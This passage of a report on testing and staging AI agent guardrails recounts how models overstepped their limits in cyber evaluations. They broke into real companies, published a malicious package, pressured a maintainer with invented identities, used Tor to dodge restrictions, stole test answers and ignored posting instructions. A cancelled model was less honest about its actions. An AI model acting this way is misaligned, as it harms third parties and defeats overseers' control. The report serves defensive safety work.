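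The uncovered rate depends on the method used to write the new cases. In the email environment with GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 31.8 percent for cases from a simple prompt and 56.4 percent for SafeAudit's. A better method might find more. The rate also depends on how well the agent follows the rules. The rules were instructions in its prompt, so some cases may have stayed unsafe because the agent didn't follow a rule that covered them. A policy engine that enforced the same rules might leave fewer unsafe cases.

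The judge is another source of error. Chen and colleagues cite an accuracy of 91.5 percent for it, so its error rate is about as large as the rates they found for GPT-5. When they repeated part of the study with a second judge, SafeAudit still found more uncovered cases than the simple prompt did.

The invoice company can apply the same idea to its own tests without a large experiment. Suppose a vendor emails the same $180 invoice twice and the agent pays it both times. Both payments go to a listed vendor, stay within every limit and pass the simulation, so the corrected configuration permits them and all the tests in the previous section still pass. To catch this, the company needs a new rule that allows only one payment per invoice number, and a test that tries to pay the same invoice again.

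## Misconfigurations that reached live systems

Researchers planted most of the faults described so far or found them by reading files. Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, three organizations reported that AI agents under test had taken unauthorized action against real people or computer systems. In each case, the network settings had allowed more than the testers expected. Reports from two software companies describe failures of a validator and a safety filter.

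Each of the five accounts comes from the organization responsible, which knows the settings best but also has a reputation to protect. The judgments below about which earlier check might have caught a fault are inferences, unless attributed to the organization that made them.

### A sealed test environment with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests of how well the company's Claude models can break into computers. In an exercise called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine in the network. A partner company, Irregular, supplied the environment for the exercises in question. The machines were not supposed to have internet access, and the model was told they had none, but they could reach the internet. Neither company knew this, and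 Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between them.

The instructions put no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and three models ended up attacking real organizations. In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

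In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to examine them. The model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the last exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise.

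Anthropic discovered these incidents by searching its old runs, not through an alarm. It began looking for signs of internet access on July 23, two days after OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident of its own. The review covered 141,006 runs, and by the next day Anthropic had found all three incidents, in six runs. The earliest dated from April, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its report hadn't noticed anything either.

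Reading the configuration might not have helped, because two companies were involved and each could have found its own part in order. A probe from inside the environment would probably have shown whether the model could reach the internet. Before each run, a script could try to load a public web page from every machine the model can use, since a single open path is enough to give it access, and cancel the run if the page loads on any of them. Anthropic likewise lists careful validation of all internet access paths and real-time log monitoring among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

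The case also fits the earlier argument about switching off two checks together. Anthropic had deliberately removed the filters and monitoring it uses with its public models, to measure what the models could do without them. Isolation was supposed to make that safe. Anthropic says the public safeguards would have blocked the behavior, so either control might have been enough if it had been working.

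The models' share of the blame is harder to determine. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend), because the models were told that everything around them was simulated. That explanation fits the research model fairly well, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

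Telling a model in its instructions that it has no internet access doesn't block any connections. If the statement is false, it can also lead the model to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

The invoice company could make this mistake in its own stress test. Suppose a contractor hosts the test bank and leaves the live bank's credentials in place. When the testers send fraudulent invoices, the agent would pay them with real money, even though its instructions say that no real money is involved. Before the first test, somebody should make a one-cent payment through the tool and check that nothing appears in the real account.

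### Internet access that the testers intended

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges on simulated networks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's models got onto the internet through a misconfiguration, whereas AISI had given its agents access on purpose.

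| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | Open |
| Actual internet access in the affected runs | Open | Open |
| Filters against misuse | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| Instructions about the internet | Said there was none | Didn't restrict its use |
| Runs reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with unauthorized actions | 6 | 10 |
| How the incident came to light | Review of old runs | Alert about outgoing traffic |

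AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found those notes and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

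AISI discovered the agent's unauthorized actions partly by chance. They began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged traffic from Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, and acknowledges that such monitoring could have caught the behavior sooner.

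A validator or proof that compared the network settings with AISI's intent would have found nothing wrong, because the two matched. But the settings allowed more than the task needed. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and hadn't anticipated that they would use it to contact people. A query like those in the section on proofs might have revealed the excess access, but only if somebody had thought to check whether the agents could message strangers.

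The one wrong setting was in the task prompt, not the network. In a number of runs, the faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models toward going out of scope. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also went out of scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. A colleague attempting the challenge from the prompt alone might have found the fault.

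AISI's experience also shows how a configuration can become unsafe without anyone editing it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. The invoice company faces a similar risk when it upgrades the model behind its agent, because the new model may use the same permitted set in ways the old one didn't. The deterministic tests can't reveal this, so the company also has to repeat its stress tests with the new model.

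### An allow-list with one vulnerable entry

OpenAI had restricted its test network much more tightly than AISI had. In OpenAI's July incident, the models were taking a test of offensive security skills in an isolated environment, with the filters against misuse switched off. They were supposed to reach only one service, a program inside OpenAI's network that fetched and stored software packages for them. The network rules apparently matched that intention, but the program, made by another company, had a security flaw that nobody knew about. The models found the flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

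OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Hugging Face also detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later technical report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on before the breach.

An allow-list names the services that an agent may contact directly, and leaves out what those services can contact in turn. If the list contains services s₁ to sₙ, and R(s) is everything that somebody in control of s could reach from it, the agent's potential reach is

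{s₁, …, sₙ} ∪ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ).

Even when a list's only entry is a package service, R(s) can be very large, because the service has to get its packages from somewhere.

A validator would have found nothing wrong with such a list, and a proof that every permitted connection goes to the package service would have been correct. Testers would have had to attack the service itself to find the flaw, and they might still have missed it. It is safer to assume that a listed service will fail at some point and to check what would stop the agent then. For instance, a separate rule could prevent the package service from connecting to anything except the registries it needs.

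The invoice company would have this problem if one of its 12 vendors were a payment processor that forwards money to any account named in the payment reference. Each payment would go to a listed vendor, as the configuration requires, but the processor could then forward the money to a stranger.

### A validator with the wrong field count

In July 2024, a CrowdStrike validator approved a configuration that the running program couldn't handle, though the failure involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and regularly receives new detection rules, which are configuration data, not code. A template lists the fields that a rule can use, and the rule gives a pattern for each one. A wildcard pattern accepts any value.

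CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of July 19, 2024, to a template that defined 21 fields, while the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The software never needed the missing value as long as every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific pattern in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value that wasn't there, and Windows computers that had received the rule crashed. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows installations were back online.

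The rule had passed the validator, which also assumed there would be 21 values. The template had passed 12 automated tests, but every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st field. It had also passed a stress test, with a rule written to match any possible value. Several earlier sets of rules had worked on customers' machines, again with wildcards. None of these tests or releases checked for a specific value in the 21st field, so each additional success provided no evidence that such a check would work.

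A single test with a specific pattern in that field would very likely have crashed a test machine instead of the customers' computers. CrowdStrike drew the same conclusion and has since added such a test for every field. Mutation testing might also have revealed the gap. If a tester replaces a wildcard with a pattern that matches nothing, at least one test should fail, and here the change would have crashed the program.

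In a guardrail, the same mistake could be much harder to notice. Suppose the invoice company adds a currency field to its rules, but the gateway never passes the currency to the engine. Every existing rule and test accepts any currency, so the missing value causes no errors. Then somebody writes a rule forbidding payments in a currency the company doesn't use. Cedar would ignore the rule, as in the earlier case of the missing `fraud_alert` field. Nothing would crash, so the company might not find out until it saw the forbidden payments on its bank statement.

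### A safety filter that stopped legitimate requests

A faulty change to a guardrail can also block useful work. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change to the safety filter behind all its Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes on February 27, 2026. Certain requests triggered faulty behavior in the filter, which then lost capacity. Customers received overload errors, and the problem also affected Google products that depend on Gemini, including software for automated customer service.

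Google Cloud doesn't explain what the change was supposed to achieve, so the intended setting is unknown. The errors suggest that the filter failed closed, but Google Cloud doesn't say whether any unfiltered answers got through.

Only some requests caused errors, so a short list of standard test prompts could easily have missed the fault. Replaying a large sample of recent requests through the changed filter would have been more likely to find it. Automated monitoring alerted the engineers 17 minutes after the errors began, and they reversed the change.

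Anthropic's open connection lasted about three months before anyone noticed. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference between them fits the earlier point that permissive mistakes are the ones that go unnoticed.

### Scans of live tool servers

Scans can measure how common a setting is only if it is visible from outside, and an agent's allow-list usually isn't. However, scans can easily test whether a tool server requires credentials, and most of the guardrails described so far depend on that requirement. If the invoice company's `pay` tool runs on a server that accepts calls from anyone, a stranger can call it directly and bypass the policy engine.

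In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined servers that use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,312 (29.00 percent) required a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth, a standard way for people to give a program limited access to their accounts. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found that only one was not a real MCP server.

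The count looks sound, but it doesn't mean that two in five servers are misconfigured. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data, so their owners may have wanted them open. One, however, belonged to a company's system for managing customer records. The company had meant it for internal use, but anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. A simple request from outside without credentials would have shown the company that its server was open. This case shows that the danger is real, but we can't use it to estimate how many of the other 3,232 servers are open by mistake.

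The percentages also describe servers, not organizations. The researchers removed duplicate addresses, but one operator can run many servers. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers that let new programs register automatically, they later set aside 387 as redundant.

Some of the open servers may be open because the first version of the MCP specification, from November 2024, didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Later versions introduced OAuth and then tightened the rules. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this rapid change may help explain the uneven security they found.

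They also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. This result probably makes the field look worse than it is, because the researchers could not test 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected.

In a second scan, reported in *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026, tested 414 of them, and found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55 percent (40.55 percent with no authentication plus 29.00 percent with a token or key). The remaining gap may be because Padilla also searched code-hosting sites and package registries, which probably contain more hobby projects.

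Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run system commands without access controls, but a few servers with many tools each could account for much of that count. The larger study deserves more weight. Padilla's is the work of one independent researcher, and its table of earlier research wrongly lists Zhou and colleagues as having made no disclosures, although they obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

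Padilla's most useful result may be how quickly the servers change. Of 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 41.6 percent had disappeared by the next one, about three days later. Padilla interprets this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but a server would also disappear if a trial had ended or its host had paused the project. Whatever the reason, a rate measured one week may not describe the servers online the next.

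Neither scan measures how often an agent's own guardrail settings are wrong. The study of 2,660 coding-agent setups described earlier examined such settings, but in public files, which may differ from what people run.

### Why the incidents give no rate

A single incident can disprove a general claim. If somebody claims that a test environment is isolated, one run that reaches the internet shows that the claim is false, even if thousands of other runs stayed inside. But the incident can't establish how often such failures happen, because that requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which one could have occurred, and here both counts are uncertain.

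The number of runs is known for two of the incidents, but comparing their rates means very little because the runs may have differed in internet access. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten among 122, or 8.2 percent. Every AISI run had open internet access. Anthropic describes its runs as ones in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but doesn't state how many had an open connection. The rate among those that did would be one in 23,500 if all of them had one, and 8.2 percent if only 73 did.

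The 8.2 percent figure doesn't generalize either, since it depends on the mix of models. By AISI's counts, Mythos 5 was involved in nine of the ten runs, out of 43 attempts, a rate of about 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 attempts, and the other five models had none in 44. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. All the agents had been told to break into something, with the filters off, whereas an agent that pays invoices works under very different conditions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other contexts.

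The count of failures is uncertain because outsiders learn about a failure only if somebody detects it and then publishes it. Suppose F failures happen, a share d of them is detected, and a share p of those is published. The number of published incidents is then

N = F × d × p.

If d is the chance that a failure is detected and p is the chance that a detected failure is published, three published incidents would imply 12 failures when both are one half, and 300 when both are one tenth. Nobody knows either value, but the accounts suggest d is well below one. The victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI's alert came from the agent's use of Tor. Companies also have little reason to announce failures such as an invoice agent overpaying a few suppliers, which would lower p.

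The publication dates can also mislead readers into seeing a sudden increase in incidents. The three reports came out within two weeks at least partly because people had started looking. OpenAI's report prompted the search that found Anthropic's incidents, some of which were already three months old.

To measure how common these mistakes are, researchers would need a random sample of deployed configurations, a record of what each owner intended, and the same checks applied to all of them. Wool's 2004 firewall study applied the same checks to every configuration, but its sample wasn't random.

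## Deployment gates, staged release and later changes

Each kind of check finds faults that the others miss, so a company has to decide what order to run them in and which results will stop a release. A release gate is a series of steps, and a new configuration can't move past a step until that step produces a result the company specified in advance. If nobody has specified which results block the release, the step only adds to the log, like the txfence warning in a job marked as successful.

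### Seven steps for the invoice agent

The first three steps can't move any real money, so the company should finish them before it tries the others.

| Step | Evidence to keep | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Validate the file | The file, its identifier and the outcome of every rule | An error, a rule the validator couldn't evaluate, or a warning nobody has explained |
| 2. Prove the key properties | The queries, the separate vendor record and the solver's answers | A possible payment to a non-vendor, an unapproved loosening, or no answer |
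| 3. Run the tests | Each decision with its reason, and the results for weakened copies | A wrong decision, or a weakened copy that passes every test without explanation |
| 4. Probe the real environment | The bank's own record of each attempt | One cent reaches an unlisted account or fails to reach a listed one |
| 5. Run in logging mode | Every payment the engine would have stopped, with a person's verdict | The engine would stop a legitimate invoice or miss a planted violation |
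| 6. Release to a small share | The ledger, approvals, refusals and the result of a shutdown drill | A payment outside the permitted set, or an agent that keeps paying during the drill |
| 7. Widen | The same evidence for each larger share | Any of the results above, or an unchecked change since step 1 |

The draft configuration fails at step 1. The corrected version passes that step once someone records why the company accepts the R6 warning about the hourly limit. If the whole engine is set to log rather than enforce, the first three steps can all succeed, and the one-cent probe in step 4 is the first to reveal the problem.

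The evidence from all seven steps must apply to the same configuration. The simplest way to ensure this is to compute an identifier from the configuration file and store it with each result, along with the versions of the model, the engine and the tools. If anybody edits the file after step 3, the identifier changes and the configuration goes back to step 1.

Anthropic now asks the outside organizations that test its pre-release models to work in a similar order. Before a run, the model under test analyzes the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the environment has no internet access. Ideally, a second sandbox surrounds the first, because a successful escape would otherwise cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. For the same reason, the invoice company's probe sends its one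 cent to another of the company's own accounts.

Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved. For the invoice company, that means deciding who pays bills above the $500 cap before the agent receives one and tries to split it into smaller payments.

### What logging mode measures

Logging mode records the engine's decisions on real requests without enforcing them. The log shows how a rule would have affected ordinary work, which is hard to predict from invented test cases.

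AWS documents one version in detail. A developer can write a rule in plain English, and according to AWS, the service translates it into Cedar, checks it against the tools' schema and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive or too restrictive. The developer can then create the policy in `LOG_ONLY` mode. AWS says the service reports two main counts for such a policy, the number of requests it matched and the number whose outcome would have changed if it had been in force (`LogOnlyDecisionFlips`). If the second count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. A third metric shows when the evaluation was incomplete, in which case a zero may be meaningless.

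The count can mislead a company that tightens a policy by replacing a permission. Suppose an active Cedar rule permits payments of up to $500 to anyone, and the company logs a new rule that permits them only to the 12 vendors. Write P for the set of requests that the active permissions match, F for those that a prohibition matches, and p for those that the new permission matches. The new permission changes a decision only for requests in

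p ∩ (not P) ∩ (not F).

Here p lies within P, so this set is empty and the count is zero whatever the traffic. Enforcing the new rule also has no effect, because the old one still permits payments to strangers. When someone deletes the old rule, the engine may refuse payments to a genuine supplier who isn't on the list, and the log won't have shown this beforehand. The company would get a useful count by logging a prohibition on payments to anyone outside the list. Each flip would then be a payment that goes through now but that the prohibition would block once enforced.

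The count can also be zero because the prohibition contains an error and Cedar ignores it. During the logging period, the company should therefore have the agent send one cent to one of the company's own unlisted accounts and check that the count rises by one.

Running totals cause a different error in logging mode. Suppose the agent has paid $1,900 today, and then invoices for $500 and $80 arrive. If the $2,000 limit were enforced, the engine would refuse the first and permit the second. In logging mode the $500 is paid, so an engine that counts actual payments reaches $2,400 and records the $80 as a refusal too, and the log overstates how much work the limit would block.

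The observation period has to be long enough to include the traffic that matters. AWS suggests days or weeks. For an invoice agent, that would cover invoices from suppliers that bill weekly, but probably not an annual insurance premium, so the company should also replay last year's invoices.

For guardrails that give a confidence score, AWS recommends choosing the threshold by comparing logged scores with human-labeled examples. Its sample commands log a policy at a threshold of 0.7, then lower the threshold to 0.65 and enforce the policy at once. The flip count from the logging period therefore misses requests that score between 0.65 and 0.7. Logging at 0.65 from the start would be safer, and it wouldn't block any requests.

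### No protection while logging lasts

AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes the engine-wide logging mode as a way to test and validate policies. In this mode, the engine enforces no limits on the invoice agent, so a single payment of $100,000 could empty the account. Even the draft policy would have capped each payment at $500, so emptying the account would have taken more than three hours.

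It's better to run one policy at a time in log-only mode and keep enforcing the others. If a new system has no other policies in force, a person can approve every payment until the logging period ends, or the company can keep only a few hundred dollars in the account. The log can't show how the agent will react to refusals, because the agent hasn't received any. An agent that has paid $600 invoices for a month may start splitting them into smaller payments on the first day of enforcement.

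Teams can also forget to leave logging mode, and a policy's status label can make this easy to miss. In AWS's sample list of policies, one entry has the status `ACTIVE` and the enforcement mode `LOG_ONLY`, so a reviewer who searches the output for "active" would count a policy that blocks nothing. The company should give every logging period an end date and name the person who will decide what happens then.

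AWS's typical lifecycle goes straight from logging to enforcement, so a company that wants an intermediate stage has to arrange one itself.

### Releasing to a small share

The invoice company could send the agent a random fifth of its invoices and put $400 in a separate account each morning. The configuration would be the same as in full use, so the earlier evidence would still apply. If a fault went unnoticed for a little under a week, the loss would be at most 7 × $400 = $2,800, compared with $14,000 at full scale. The invoices should be a random sample because a trial on the simplest ones would provide little evidence about the rest.

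A small share limits the loss better than it measures the risk. After 60 payments without a mistake, the formula from the section on stress tests gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 percent

on the rate of mistakes, and that assumes the payments are independent.

Still, limited use can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, paused access, and built new evaluations from what it had learned. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. A short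 test might have ended before the model found the vulnerability.

Organizations can also expand an agent's permissions in stages. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI advises organizations bringing agents into security work to start with read-only scans and alert reviews before adding live triage and limited automated actions, with people still overseeing high-impact decisions. An invoice agent could similarly start by preparing payments for a person to send.

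Each failure found after release should become a test for the next release. Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed the behavior in its July incidents, so Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay shows that the system would catch this attack again, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would catch a different one, because OpenAI built the monitoring after it knew about the attack.

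### Changes that call for a new check

A configuration that passed every step can become unsafe without an edit, and the kind of change determines which steps to repeat.

The configuration file, the proofs and the deterministic tests remain valid when the company switches to a new model, but it has to repeat the stress tests and the small-scale release.

New tools need their own proofs and tests, even if the policy file stays the same. The company should also recheck what the agent can do by combining the new tools with `pay`.

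An update to the policy engine can change what the same configuration file means. If a new version starts to skip empty lists, a file that used an empty list to block all payments would allow payments to anyone. After an update, all the steps need repeating, starting with a check that the formulas used in the proofs still describe how the engine behaves.

The **environment** includes the network, the bank's interface, stored vendor details, licenses and credentials. Most changes to it don't touch the configuration file, so the company should run the step 4 probes on a schedule, such as every night, as well as when somebody reports a change. Anthropic asks evaluators to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation, not just at setup.

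A safeguard may also not cover every workflow. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was missing from one workflow for eleven months. Tests of the safeguard could not have revealed this, because the safeguard was never part of that workflow. The invoice company needs to list every way its money can leave and probe each one.

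Settings also drift from the approved version through small changes that nobody reviews together. For example, someone might switch a policy to logging during an outage and forget to switch it back, or a contractor might add a vendor directly in the live system. A program can detect drift by regularly comparing the live settings with the approved copy. Trend Micro's *Configure policy engine for AgentCore gateway* describes a narrower check for AWS gateways without a policy engine and gives a command to attach one in enforcing mode. The sample command also sets the gateway's authorizer type to `NONE`, so a gateway could pass this check and still accept calls without authenticating the caller.

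Some restrictions drift more easily than others. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scale for the strength of sandbox restrictions. At level 1, the program inside the sandbox can ignore the restriction. At level 2, the program can't ignore it, but an operator can reconfigure it. At level 3, the operating system's kernel enforces the restriction, which can't be reversed once applied. At level 4, the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. An invoice agent's daily limit in a policy file is at level 2. An account that holds only $400 is closer to level 4, because editing the file doesn't add money to the account. The project behind the scale has scored 26 products and supplies a probe to test the claims, but nearly all the scores come from reading documentation.

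### Approving a loosening

Since excessive permissions can go unnoticed for months, changes that loosen a guardrail should need stronger approval than changes that tighten it. The solver query described earlier can automatically classify most changes as one or the other.

One person should be able to tighten a policy immediately, for instance to stop payments to a vendor whose email account has been hacked. Loosening a policy should require approval from someone who didn't propose the change, a written reason and, if the need is temporary, an expiry date. The approver should see a counterexample showing what the change would allow ("this permits $300 to vendor_01 without approval") as well as the edited line.

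Three changes that loosen guardrails are easy to miss. The first is emptying a list on an engine that skips empty lists. The second is restoring an older configuration file after a fault, which can bring back permissions the company has since removed. The third is switching the whole engine to logging mode, which needs the strongest approval.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the written safety argument for each training run of its most advanced models, and that each of them be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the argument in their performance reviews. As with an engine's checks, adding a reviewer with a veto can only shrink the set of approved runs. But this gives no protection if each reviewer assumes that the others have read the document.

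Loosening a guardrail also requires a condition that someone can test. In October, OpenAI said it would train its frontier models without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI didn't say what those safeguards would be. The invoice company could set a more specific condition, such as "raise the daily limit to $3,000 after 300 payments with no error and two successful shutdown drills".

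### Duties, recommendations and intentions

The configuration-management controls in NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, require US federal agencies to analyze how a change would affect security before making it, and to restrict who can make changes. For systems of moderate or high impact, agencies must also formally approve changes, keep records of them and test them before finalizing them. Private companies can adopt these controls voluntarily, and they match the gate above quite closely.

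Guidance written for AI is less specific. According to a TechRadar article, neither NIST's AI Risk Management Framework nor the agent-security lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, were designed to score an individual sandbox. The article describes the framework as concerned with how an organization governs risk, and the lists as useful checklists of threats and mitigations.

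Some duties apply to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles the risks covered by the EU's AI Act and a California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, and it will consider at least every six months whether its most capable models need an update. These triggers resemble those for an invoice agent, but the reports cover OpenAI's models, not its customers' guardrail settings.

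Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators fall between a duty and a recommendation. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and it resumed outside cyber evaluations with them in place. It says it also follows them internally. They don't apply to ordinary customers.

OpenAI's strictest rules are internal requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's policy had already committed it to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), work on its Astra models must meet the company's strictest security standard, and many workloads would stay paused until they did. OpenAI considered each workload separately before letting it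 resume, so this step was a release gate in the sense used here.

The guidelines of September 29, which include the managers' veto, are weaker. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page calls them initial guidelines, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company describing such safety arguments as "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover the reinforcement learning stage of training, not deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review as required before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An outsider can't verify from these documents how strictly the company applies any of this.

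It is harder to find out how many ordinary companies test their guardrails before release. Laboratories and vendors publish their own procedures, but companies that have none don't appear in the published record. A survey could help. Researchers would learn more by asking when a test last stopped a release than by asking whether a company tests its guardrails, because a company that runs a validator and ignores its warnings could honestly say that it does. They would also need to disclose who paid for the survey, since many likely sponsors sell testing tools.

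### Delay and ignored warnings

Gates add expense and delay for the laboratories. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running it. Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the delay seems reasonable.

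A gate can also stop a product that a company badly wants to sell. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to exceed its permissions. The decision is good evidence that the tests could block a release, although the previous version was less than a month old, so OpenAI had less to lose by waiting.

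The invoice company's costs are much smaller. Suppose holding back a release costs $500 in staff time and late fees, and releasing something like the draft would cost $100,000. The gate pays for itself if more than one in 200 (500 ÷ 100,000) of the releases it holds back would have caused that loss. A change that only tightens the policy has a far smaller possible loss, so it can go through with fewer steps.

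False alarms are a more serious problem than delay, because people learn to ignore a gate that often raises them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edits are dangerous, and a checker flags nine of them along with a tenth of the 990 harmless ones. Only nine of its 108 alarms are real, so a reviewer who dismisses every alarm will be right 11 times out of 12. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise. Both changes are necessary, because stricter criteria alone would give the reviewers more work without making the alarms more reliable.

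Staff can acknowledge a warning without acting on it. In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet through a gap in its sandbox. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026) reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Under guidelines published after the incident, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges such an alert in time, but that wouldn't have helped here because the reviewer had acknowledged it.

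For the invoice agent, the safer rule is to stop payments as soon as a serious alert arrives and resume them only when a named person has recorded a reason. A false alarm then delays a few invoices. The company should test this in the shutdown drill by having someone acknowledge the alert and do nothing else, then checking the bank's ledger to see whether the payments stopped.
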